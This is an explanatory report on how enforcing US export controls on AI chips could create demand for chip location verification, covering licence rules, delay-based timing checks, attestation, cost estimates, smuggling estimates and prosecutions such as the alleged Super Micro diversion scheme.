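# Export-control enforcement as a source of demand for chip verification technology

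## AI chip export controls and the argument that enforcing them creates demand for verification

Export controls are legal limits on sending a product or technology abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to the most powerful chips for training and running artificial intelligence, mainly to keep those chips out of China. Smugglers still get some of them there. Efforts to stop the smuggling have led members of Congress and the chip designer Nvidia to take up tools that can check a chip's location after it is sold. Researchers who study possible international agreements on AI are interested in the same tools, because governments that agreed to limit AI development would need some way to check one another's chips. No such agreement exists yet, so the tools can't get funding through one. The question is whether enforcing export controls can provide the customers and money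 instead.

### Which chips, and what a licence does

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers US export controls on AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first of these controls, which covered certain advanced chips, computers that contain them, and items bound for Chinese supercomputers. BIS cited China's military modernisation, including its policy of "military-civil fusion", which puts civilian technology to military use. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened the controls and simplified the definition of the chips. The regulations classify the chips as 3A090 and the computers as 4A090. The controls cover data-centre processors such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

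A licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a particular export, and how hard it is to get depends on the chip and the destination. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant should expect a refusal, while under case-by-case review BIS and other agencies weigh each application on its facts. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for sales from the United States to users in China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 on "total processing performance", the regulations' measure of computing speed, and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Faster chips stay under the presumption of denial. The exporter must also certify, among other things, that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half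 of those to American customers, that the recipient screens its own users, and that an independent American laboratory will test a sample before the chips leave the country.

Whether a chip sale needs a licence depends on the buyer's nationality as well as its location. Since November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a licence even if the chips go to its premises in a third country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* that BIS restated this in guidance in May 2026.

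The newest rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. It adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion (legally exported chips reaching a buyer, place or use that the rules forbid). Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also covers rented computing. An exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 570 chips at the January rule's performance ceiling.

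### How an exporter loses sight of a chip

Some end customers buy chips directly from Nvidia, while others buy complete machines from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo. Much of the trade also passes through distributors, which usually sell through resellers rather than directly to end customers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, count only a few major distributors, including TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, but describe the resellers as a diffuse network of smaller firms around the world. A server can change hands several times, in more than one jurisdiction, before anyone uses it.

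Legal responsibility also weakens as chips are resold. Nvidia or a server builder is not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless it has "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. Under this standard, a seller must make inquiries when a transaction looks suspicious and may not deliberately avoid information that would reveal a diversion. The foreign reseller is also liable, because American export law still applies to the chips after they leave the country. BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign firms by itself, but a criminal case requires an indictment by the Department of Justice and then extradition. Even tracing the chips may require a foreign company's records, and Avellar and Grunewald think this could be impractical without a formal arrangement with that company's government.

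BIS's licence applications and export filings list quantities and end users, so BIS can add up what a customer has received over the years. These records do not show which chips are in the customer's data centre today, and the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. (Data centres with a special pre-approved status must keep such logs and report twice a year.) The problem is worse inside China. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Tang and Tran (2026) expect even the licensed H200 sales to be hard to audit, because buyers can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide the real user.

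### What verification means

Verification means gathering information that shows with high confidence whether a party is complying with a rule or agreement. For exported chips, Avellar and Grunewald split the task into determining where the chip is, who has acquired it or has access to it, and what it is computing.

Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its owner or exporter says it is. An inspector can check serial numbers in a data centre, or a server at a known place can time a chip's replies to put an upper limit on its distance. The timing only helps if the right chip is replying. Attestation checks this by having the chip prove its identity and state cryptographically, using a secret key stored in the chip. Serial-number stickers are a poor substitute for attestation. In a 2026 case, prosecutors allege that men linked to Super Micro put such stickers on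 dummy servers to fool inspectors.

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) that helps check or enforce rules about the chip's use. The term covers both attestation, which only supplies information, and locks that could slow or disable a chip. Buyers care a great deal about the difference. According to Tang and Tran, Nvidia has stressed that its location software is not a "kill switch".

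### The argument in steps

The case for export enforcement as a stepping stone to international verification goes like this:

1. An international agreement on AI would need ways to check chips, since the most capable AI systems depend on large numbers of them.
2. No such agreement exists, so no treaty obliges anyone to buy or build the tools.
3. Export enforcement needs some of the same tools now, to find out whether chips have stayed where the licence or the sales contract put them.
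4. A domestic mandate could therefore pay for the tools and test them first, years before any treaty might call for them.

Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a narrow setting in which to test mechanisms that would help enforcement immediately and could later support broader agreements.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine what a far-reaching agreement would involve. They expect an international body to need a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, as well as a trusted chip design. It is hard to see who would commission all this without knowing it would be used.

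The argument depends most on its third step, which is only partly true. Export officials and treaty inspectors would both want to confirm that a particular chip is at its declared site. But export controls apply to chips that go abroad, and an agreement between the United States and China would also have to cover chips in American data centres and chips that China makes for itself. If the agreement limited how developers train powerful models, inspectors would also need to know what the chips were computing, which they could not learn from the chips' location. Export enforcement might therefore produce a working method of identifying and locating chips, perhaps with a registry, but do little to solve the harder problem of checking how they are used.

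The fourth step says only what a mandate could do. Whether anything of the kind is happening depends on what one accepts as demand.

### Three forms of demand

Demand for chip verification can take the form of a legal requirement, as shown by a law, regulation or licence condition in force that specifies the check, who must carry it out and a consequence for failure. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for exported advanced chips. The vote is good evidence of political support, but the bill obliges no one to install anything unless it becomes law.

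The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security sets a modest precedent. It requires the laboratory that tests the chips to have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale, so a licence condition has in effect created work for private, independent checkers. However, they test the chip's performance before it leaves the country, which does not show where it is six months later. The motive was also mixed, because sending the chips through an American laboratory allows the government to collect a 25 per cent tariff, as Tang and Tran point out.

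Purchase is a stricter test of demand because someone has to pay for the tool. Contracts, published prices, or a line in an agency's budget for location checks would count as evidence. A bigger enforcement budget alone would be weak evidence, since BIS could spend all of it on investigators. Even wide use of a free product in data centres is not evidence of purchase, although the product's maker does bear its cost.

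The remaining form is development under political pressure, where a company builds a tool or pushes its customers to use it because it fears something worse. The evidence here is less direct, consisting of the company's stated reasons and the timing of its decisions relative to bills, investigations and new rules. It is hard to show that the company would not have done the same thing without the pressure.

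Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported on 30 November that Nvidia will require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring service for data-centre chips. Nvidia gave possible smuggling and diversion as the reason. It announced the requirement eleven days after the remote-access rule took effect, together with its plans for applying that rule. The existence of Fleet Intelligence is weak evidence that export-control pressure creates demand for verification, since operators have ordinary commercial reasons to monitor their machines. Nvidia's decision to make it compulsory for foreign neoclouds is much stronger evidence. However, Nvidia could reverse that decision, so this kind of demand is less secure than demand created by a statute.

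### Two doubts

The government may want better enforcement and still have little use for technology in the chip. Of the ten methods that Avellar and Grunewald describe, only delay-based location verification works mainly through the chip's own features. The others rely on people to inspect sites, check documents, screen customers or recall chips for examination. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis of the 2025 version of the Chip Security Act by the Washington think tank CSIS, favours more investigators, more staff abroad and closer intelligence sharing with allies. It notes that a chip at the same location in Singapore might serve either an American university or a Chinese military contractor. The November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security takes a similar approach by requiring "robust due diligence" on customers, which is the natural response to a company that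 rents computing power and never moves a chip.

This doubt is serious, but the methods can also work together. BIS is short of staff and cannot visit every data centre. Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based checks as highly effective and not invasive. They also rate on-site inspections as highly effective, but these are labour-intensive and costly. Their rating of the delay-based method is a forecast, since they class it as novel, meaning that nobody yet uses it to verify compliance with export controls. Tang and Tran make the more cautious claim that location signals can help investigators decide which chips to look into because they have stopped reporting or turned up in an unexpected country. However, CSIS observes that big cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and that some data centres have no outside connection, so a missing signal alone does not show diversion. Tang and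 Tran also think that tighter rules on cloud access could push some buyers back towards smuggled hardware, which would make it more valuable to know where chips are.

The second doubt is that a tool built for one government may not suit a treaty. Aarne and Petrie warn that commercial security designs are often too weak for high-stakes verification between states, and that a suspicious government may accept only a design it helped to create. China has already voiced such suspicions. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied the allegation. However, Aarne and Petrie expect that an international body would begin with an interim standard built from existing technology, and tools with a record in export enforcement would be obvious candidates.

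## How timed signals can show where a chip is

Delay-based location verification relies on a physical limit: no signal travels faster than light. A chip that answers a message within a few thousandths of a second cannot be thousands of kilometres from the sender. Computer scientists designed most schemes of this kind to check whether cloud companies were keeping customers' data in the country they had promised. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne, applied the idea to exported AI chips. (IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is an American think tank.)

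IAPS puts the accuracy of GPS at roughly 3 to 100 metres, compared with 10 to 1,000 kilometres for timing. However, GPS signals often cannot reach chips inside a data centre, and they are easy to fake. A timed reply is harder to fake because no signal can travel faster than light.

### The exchange between server and chip

A single check has three steps:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a random number.
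2. The chip signs the number with its secret attestation key and sends the result back.
3. The server measures how long the reply took and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.

The server has to challenge the chip with a new number each time. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that if a number were repeated, someone could store the chip's answer and send it again after moving the chip. The numbers must also be impossible to guess, or someone could prepare the answers in advance. The server can do all the timing with its own clock, so nobody has to trust the chip's clock.

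Most AI chips cannot run this exchange alone. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned implementation plan that shares its title with the IAPS report, proposes that the ordinary processor (CPU) in the same machine handle the connection. The CPU should only pass on messages that the AI chip has signed, and should have no way to copy the key. The owner also has to let the messages through the data centre's firewall, so the method needs the owner's cooperation, which a law, a licence or a sales contract would have to secure.

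### From a delay to a distance

The server turns the time into a limit on distance with one formula:

*d* ≤ *v* × (*t* − *p*) ÷ 2

Here *d* is the chip's distance from the landmark, *v* is the signal's speed, *t* is the round-trip time and *p* is the time the chip takes to prepare its reply. The formula divides by two because the signal covers that distance twice. The outward and return routes may differ, but neither can be shorter than a straight line, so the limit still holds.

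The server should subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could prepare its reply. If it subtracts more, the calculated distance will be too small, and the server may clear a chip that is further away than it appears. The effect is small for a well-designed signing process. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) puts the cryptographic work in its own design at about 10 microseconds, which corresponds to 1 kilometre.

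Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a landmark in Singapore sends a chip a signal and receives a valid reply 4 milliseconds later, and the processing time is too small to matter. The chip is then at most 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, China, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because the round trip would take about 26 milliseconds even through a perfectly straight fibre.

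Radio and laser links can beat fibre, because light moves faster through air and space. In a vacuum it covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and no signal can do better. If the server assumes this higher speed, the 4-millisecond reply puts the chip within 600 kilometres, and the minimum round trip to Shenzhen falls to about 17.3 milliseconds. The chip still passes, but a slower one might not:

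| Round trip to Singapore | Maximum distance, fibre speed | Maximum distance, vacuum speed | Does this rule out Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km | Yes |
| 16 ms | 1,600 km | 2,400 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only if the signal could go no faster than in fibre |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | No |

The 30-millisecond reply in the last row could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in a Singapore data centre with a congested connection. Traffic, detours and slow equipment all add time, but nothing can reduce the delay below the physical minimum. A short delay therefore proves that the chip is near, but if the delay is long, the chip could be almost anywhere inside a very large circle.

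Real networks add a lot of delay. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. It also traced a message from Moscow to New York that went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 kilometres instead of the direct 7,500.

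For the same reason, an owner gains little by slowing a chip's replies on purpose. Slower replies only enlarge the area where the chip could be, perhaps to the whole globe, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that such a broad result could itself be a warning sign. Officials could not treat every slow reply as evidence of smuggling, but a slow reply does give them a reason to ask the owner for more information.

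### A test case with real network times

IAPS applied the formula to measured internet delays between Asian cities. In its example, a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The one-way time between data centres in the two cities was 4.665 milliseconds, which gives a maximum distance of 933 kilometres at fibre speed. China is outside that circle. North Korea is partly inside it, but IAPS thinks a signal from a chip there would be unlikely to reach Osaka so quickly because the country is so isolated from the internet. If the company instead sold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time would be 24.24 milliseconds and the maximum distance 4,848 kilometres. This limit would no longer rule out China, and the case would merit investigation.

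The stricter vacuum calculation raises the Tokyo chip's limit to about 1,400 kilometres. Shanghai is only about 1,370 kilometres from Osaka, so an honest company's chip that had never left Tokyo would fail the test. After trying the vacuum speed on real network times, IAPS suspected that such failures would be common, perhaps affecting more than half of cases.

A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem in this example. More generally, whoever runs the system has to choose between assuming fibre speed, which could underestimate a chip's distance if the link is faster, and assuming vacuum speed, which requires more landmarks close to the chips. The choice affects the cost of the network and how many honest owners have to answer questions.

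### Telling countries apart, and telling buildings apart

Timing from a single landmark shows only that the chip is somewhere inside a circle around that landmark. With several landmarks, the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes that each landmark send about 20 messages in a row and keep the fastest reply, because it has the least unnecessary delay.

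Engineers can shrink the area further by replacing the physical limit with a statistical estimate. The landmarks' locations are known, so timing messages between them shows how delay usually relates to distance on the local network. The unsigned plan cites a 2022 test by Kohls and Diaz in Europe, which used 80 landmarks and had a median error of less than 100 kilometres. Another group reached similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page for that bill, claims precision of about 50 miles (80 kilometres). According to IAPS, recent algorithms have brought the median error below 10 kilometres where landmark coverage is excellent.

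These estimates are more useful than the speed-of-light limit but less certain. A median error of 100 kilometres means half the results are off by more than that, and a change in internet routing can make the calibration wrong. The unsigned plan therefore recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip.

An error of this size is acceptable for most export enforcement, which usually needs to establish only whether a chip is outside China. IAPS thinks a few landmarks each would be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are far from restricted countries. In East Asia and parts of South-East Asia and Eastern Europe, it expects to need a landmark for each large city or small region. Checking a chip's location is harder near borders. Gdańsk in Poland, for example, is only about 100 kilometres from the Russian territory of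 Kaliningrad. The unsigned plan calls for especially dense coverage around Taiwan and between the two Koreas.

The 4-millisecond reply would not be enough for some licence conditions, such as one that allowed a chip to be used only in Singapore. The reply would rule out China but not Malaysia, because Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometres from Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor is just across a narrow strait.

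Identifying the building a chip is in is much harder. An extra 100 metres of fibre adds one microsecond to a signal's round trip, while delays on the ordinary internet vary by milliseconds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of methods for checking an AI treaty, describes timed tracking as having relatively low precision. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes a secure processor to accompany AI chips, says precision could be very high if a trusted landmark were very close to the chip. In practice, the landmark would have to be in or beside the data centre and have a fast, steady connection to the chip.

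A simulation by Rajaraman and colleagues shows how hard it is to get a steady connection. They gave a chip its own 5G radio, so that its replies would bypass the data centre's computers. On an ordinary 5G connection, replies from a chip that had not moved took about 27 to 57 milliseconds. With a special low-latency setting, the gap between the fastest replies and the slowest that the server would accept fell from 39.28 to 2.60 milliseconds. Each millisecond of variation adds about 100 kilometres of uncertainty, so this still leaves about 260 kilometres. To tie a chip to an approved site, the design would use the phone company's record of which 5G cell the chip was connected to, but the researchers did not simulate this step. Each site would also need a private 5G cell, and each chip would need new hardware.

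Export officials can therefore do much of their work with a method too coarse for treaty inspectors checking a declared data centre. An advantage of the low precision is that it reveals little about the owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* even suggests that a chip could work out its own position and report only that it is in an allowed area.

### The prototype and the cost of a network

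The method has worked in a demonstration on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype successful but "rudimentary", and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that it used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial cloud service, as landmarks. CAIS Action Fund also refers to working prototypes on the H100. None of the three sources names the builder or gives the measured delays and error, so the demonstration is good evidence that an H100 can take part in such an exchange, but it does not show how precisely the chip could be located. The European and American precision figures come from tests on other networked computers.

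The H100 needs no new hardware for location verification because it already supports attestation. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia would need only a firmware update. Based on his experience as a firmware engineer at Intel, he did not expect the update to take much work. Nvidia's monitoring software estimates location from the delay in reaching Nvidia-run servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

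Estimates of how long a full system would take vary. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, and Avellar and Grunewald list the method among those that could be ready in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the method as highly feasible but estimates two to four years. The longer estimate may reflect the harder task of satisfying several governments.

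Cost estimates also differ, even though they all trace back to the same think tank. Avellar and Grunewald put firmware development at less than $1 million and the landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and credit both figures to Brass and Aarne. According to Transformer, the server figure is based on 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year. But the summary of Brass and Aarne's 2024 report puts the total much lower, at less than $1 million to set up the system and maintain it for several years.

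Part of the gap comes from the number of landmarks. The 2024 report puts the number at several dozen at most, which is plausible if the aim is only to show that chips are outside restricted countries. A larger network would give more precise results, and AI Frontiers cites research showing good accuracy worldwide with fewer than 500 landmarks. The price of each server must differ too, since 40 servers at $25,000 would cost $1 million in the first year alone. The higher estimate is safer for planning, although renting capacity from cloud companies, as the H100 demonstration did, might lower the cost.

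Even $12.5 million a year is small for a company of Nvidia's size, so one chip designer could pay for the landmark network without waiting for government funding. The estimates leave out the cost of staff to investigate failed checks, which could be considerable if many chips fail despite being where their owners say they are. The larger difficulty is giving designers a reason to build the system and owners a reason to keep their chips connected to it.

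### What the timing cannot establish

The method works only while a chip is running and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald note that it reveals little about chips in shipping or storage, and Transformer reports that smugglers typically divert chips in transit, along established trade routes. A timing check would therefore not catch the diversion as it happened. At best it would show later that a chip had never made contact, or had done so from a place where the landmarks could not confirm its location. The unsigned plan would have owners report resales and retired chips, so that officials could tell when a chip had an ordinary reason for not responding. For data centres with no outside connection, the Chip Security Act would accept other evidence, such as an on-site audit. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre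 at Georgetown University, judged in a September 2026 assessment that timing and physical inspection are the most feasible combination.

Location checks also depend on the chip's key remaining secret, because another machine with the key could answer in the chip's place. Petrie says that Nvidia stores the key on the chip itself and that it is very hard to remove without highly specialised tools. Tee and Happel are less reassured, because Nvidia did not design the security features protecting the key to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* similarly argues that better physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy.

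Tee and Happel propose to identify chips by tiny differences that arise in manufacturing. Their software makes the different parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed forms a fingerprint. They tested it in 480 runs on 24 Nvidia H200 chips. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100 per cent.

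This result is promising, though from a small sample, but the method doesn't yet combine well with timing. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a 1 per cent variation in running time would produce an error of 29 milliseconds, which is longer than the minimum round trip through fibre between Singapore and Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise that the computation must take a consistent time and that nobody should be able to speed it up. They have yet to show that the fingerprints stay the same as chips age, travel and change temperature.

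The landmarks and the networks between them have to be trustworthy as well. A landmark is an ordinary server, and an attacker who controlled it could report false times. IAPS wants landmarks close to restricted countries to get better measurements, but servers there are also easier for those countries' agents to reach. The unsigned plan favours a method of combining measurements that stays accurate even if a fraction of the landmarks are compromised.

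IAPS concludes that skilled and determined opponents could probably defeat the method, but that it would still be worth having, just as a spam filter is useful even if it misses some spam. IAPS expects timing checks to deter companies that depend on good relations with regulators. The checks would probably deter shell companies too, since these want to avoid discovery and would have to fake their chips' location convincingly for as long as the chips were running. A government that did not mind getting caught would be much harder to stop. IAPS calls for provably secure hardware or software against such opponents, and it puts treaty verification and the most difficult export cases in this category.

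## Smuggling prosecutions and the Megaspeed inquiry

Lawmakers who want mandatory location checks give smuggling as the reason, so the case for the checks depends on how much smuggling there is and how smugglers do it. Nobody has a reliable count. The evidence is a few prosecutions, a larger body of investigative journalism, and statistical models that extrapolate from both.

### Estimates of the scale

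The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025). The 140,000 figure is the median result of a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity and works out the total.

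The simulation covers two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy large volumes directly from server builders or chip designers, and send some of the chips to China. The researchers based the number of fronts and the size of orders on reported cases where they could. They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 Nvidia H100s, although they call these data patchy and probably unreliable. At the median estimate, smuggling supplied about 10 per cent of the computing capacity for training AI that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

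*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, gives a later estimate covering the two years through 2025. Its median estimate of the total is 660,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit that weights each chip by its speed relative to an H100, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI used two methods to reach this figure. It first added up alleged diversions outside China and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. It then estimated sales on the Chinese grey market from the number of vendors and their reported volumes, which gave 700,000. The biggest uncertainty in the first method is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and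 corporate fraud, but it considers rates from 10 to 80 per cent. For the same known cases, a 10 per cent rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80 per cent rate.

Epoch AI also compares its results, as numbers of chips, with those of CNAS and a projection by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk:

| Estimate | Period | Median number of chips | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 |
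| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1,012,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |

The medians are close, but the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its grey-market estimate partly on the CNAS work. The CNAS study also recommended software-based location checks and proposed that BIS make periodic proof of location a condition of importing chips, so the same researchers produced the original estimate and called for the verification technology. That does not make their estimate wrong. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, has also said he worries that the smuggling it catches is "just the tip of the iceberg".

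Two cases, neither of which a jury has heard, account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged chip diversions. Epoch attributes 141,000 H100-equivalents to the Super Micro case and 111,000 to Megaspeed, out of a total of about 282,000.

### The Super Micro indictment

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men linked to an American server maker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* does not name the company, which is widely believed to be Super Micro. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment charged each man with conspiring to violate export-control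 law, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and with two further counts, conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years each.

Prosecutors allege that a South-East Asian company, which they call Company-1, ordered the servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. They then went to Company-1, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1 executives allegedly prepared false documents to convince the manufacturer that Company-1 was the end user.

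The $2.5 billion that news reports often give as the value of the scheme is Company-1's total spending on servers in 2024 and 2025. The Department of Justice gives a figure for only part of the alleged diversion, at least $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI assumes a total diversion of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, noting that the indictment also alleges that most of Company-1's servers went to China.

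To hide the missing servers, the defendants allegedly had thousands of non-working replicas set up in rented storage. They showed some to the manufacturer's auditors in August 2025 and used some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Security cameras filmed them. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection.

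Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the indictment. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men. Sun's plea makes the prosecutors' general account much more credible, but they still have to prove what Liaw and Chang knew and did.

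### What a location check would have caught

A timing check could not have stopped these servers on their way to China. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* divides smuggling into four stages: buying the goods, evading customs controls, leaving port, and transshipment through another country. All four normally end before anyone in China switches the chips on, so the first sign of smuggling would have been a slow reply or no reply.

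In this case, officials might have had trouble interpreting a chip's failure to report its location, because Company-1 claimed to be storing the servers, and chips in storage can fail to report for innocent reasons. A location rule would therefore need a deadline. If every chip had to report from its declared site within 60 days of delivery, unless the owner gave an explanation that an inspector could check, the servers that allegedly went to China by mid-May 2025 would have been overdue by about mid-July. That was a month before the manufacturer's audit and five months before the government's inspection. The missed deadline would have come too late to recover those servers, but it could have stopped later orders in a scheme that prosecutors say ran for many months and grew more brazen.

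Attestation could have exposed the replicas during the inspection, without any landmark servers. An inspector could have asked for a sample of servers to be switched on and had each chip prove its identity, which a replica cannot do. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors take an even simpler precaution by checking that the equipment works and looking for signs of tampering on the labels. The Super Micro case is therefore stronger evidence for better inspections, aided by attestation, than for a worldwide timing network.

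### What followed the indictment

Supporters of location checks responded within a day. On 20 March, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, who sponsor the Chip Security Act in the two chambers, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In the letter, published by Senator Cotton's office (2026), they described the dummy servers and the hair dryers and asked the department to begin requiring technical measures against diversion without waiting for the bill to become law. Their request explicitly links the case to demand for this type of technology.

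The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill six days later. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment had given the effort "new urgency." However, the sponsors had introduced the bill in May 2025, ten months before the indictment, so the case cannot be why they originally wanted location checks.

Lawmakers also gave other reasons for the bill. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast spoke generally of repeated Chinese espionage, theft and diversion. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* (2026) traced the bill to a report on the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips. The indictment probably brought the bill more attention and gave its sponsors a vivid example.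 The committee vote was unanimous, so there is little reason to think it would have failed without the indictment.

The Commerce Department could have acted on the letter immediately, but its main rule since then, on remote access to chips, relies instead on sellers to check their customers. The indictment strengthened political demand for location technology but did not lead the department to require it.

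### Other prosecutions

The Super Micro case is unusual mainly for its size. Under the current Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling, according to a joint statement the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) issued on 16 November.

On 25 March 2026, the day before the committee vote, the Department of Justice announced a case against two Americans and a Chinese national. The Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026) says they plotted to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 per chip, compared with $50,000 per chip, servers included, for an order of 2,400 H100s in the CNAS study, so the 600 items may have been complete servers. The House select committee on China called the case a "wake-up call" and recommended passing the Chip Security Act, so this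 prosecution is also explicitly linked to the bill. It is a weaker argument for the technology, because if investigators stopped the plan before delivery, a location check would have had nothing to detect.

Another prosecution involved Hao Global, where a plea agreement indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China, according to Epoch AI. A timing check could in principle have shown that these chips were not at an approved site, but whether anyone would have run it depends on how the smugglers bought them. The Cotton and Huizenga letter describes Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a smuggling ring that used straw purchasers (people who buy on behalf of a hidden buyer) and removed the manufacturer's labels. Removing a label does not affect a key inside the chip. However, if a straw purchaser buys chips within the United States, the seller may not see an export, and a location requirement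 tied to exports might not apply.

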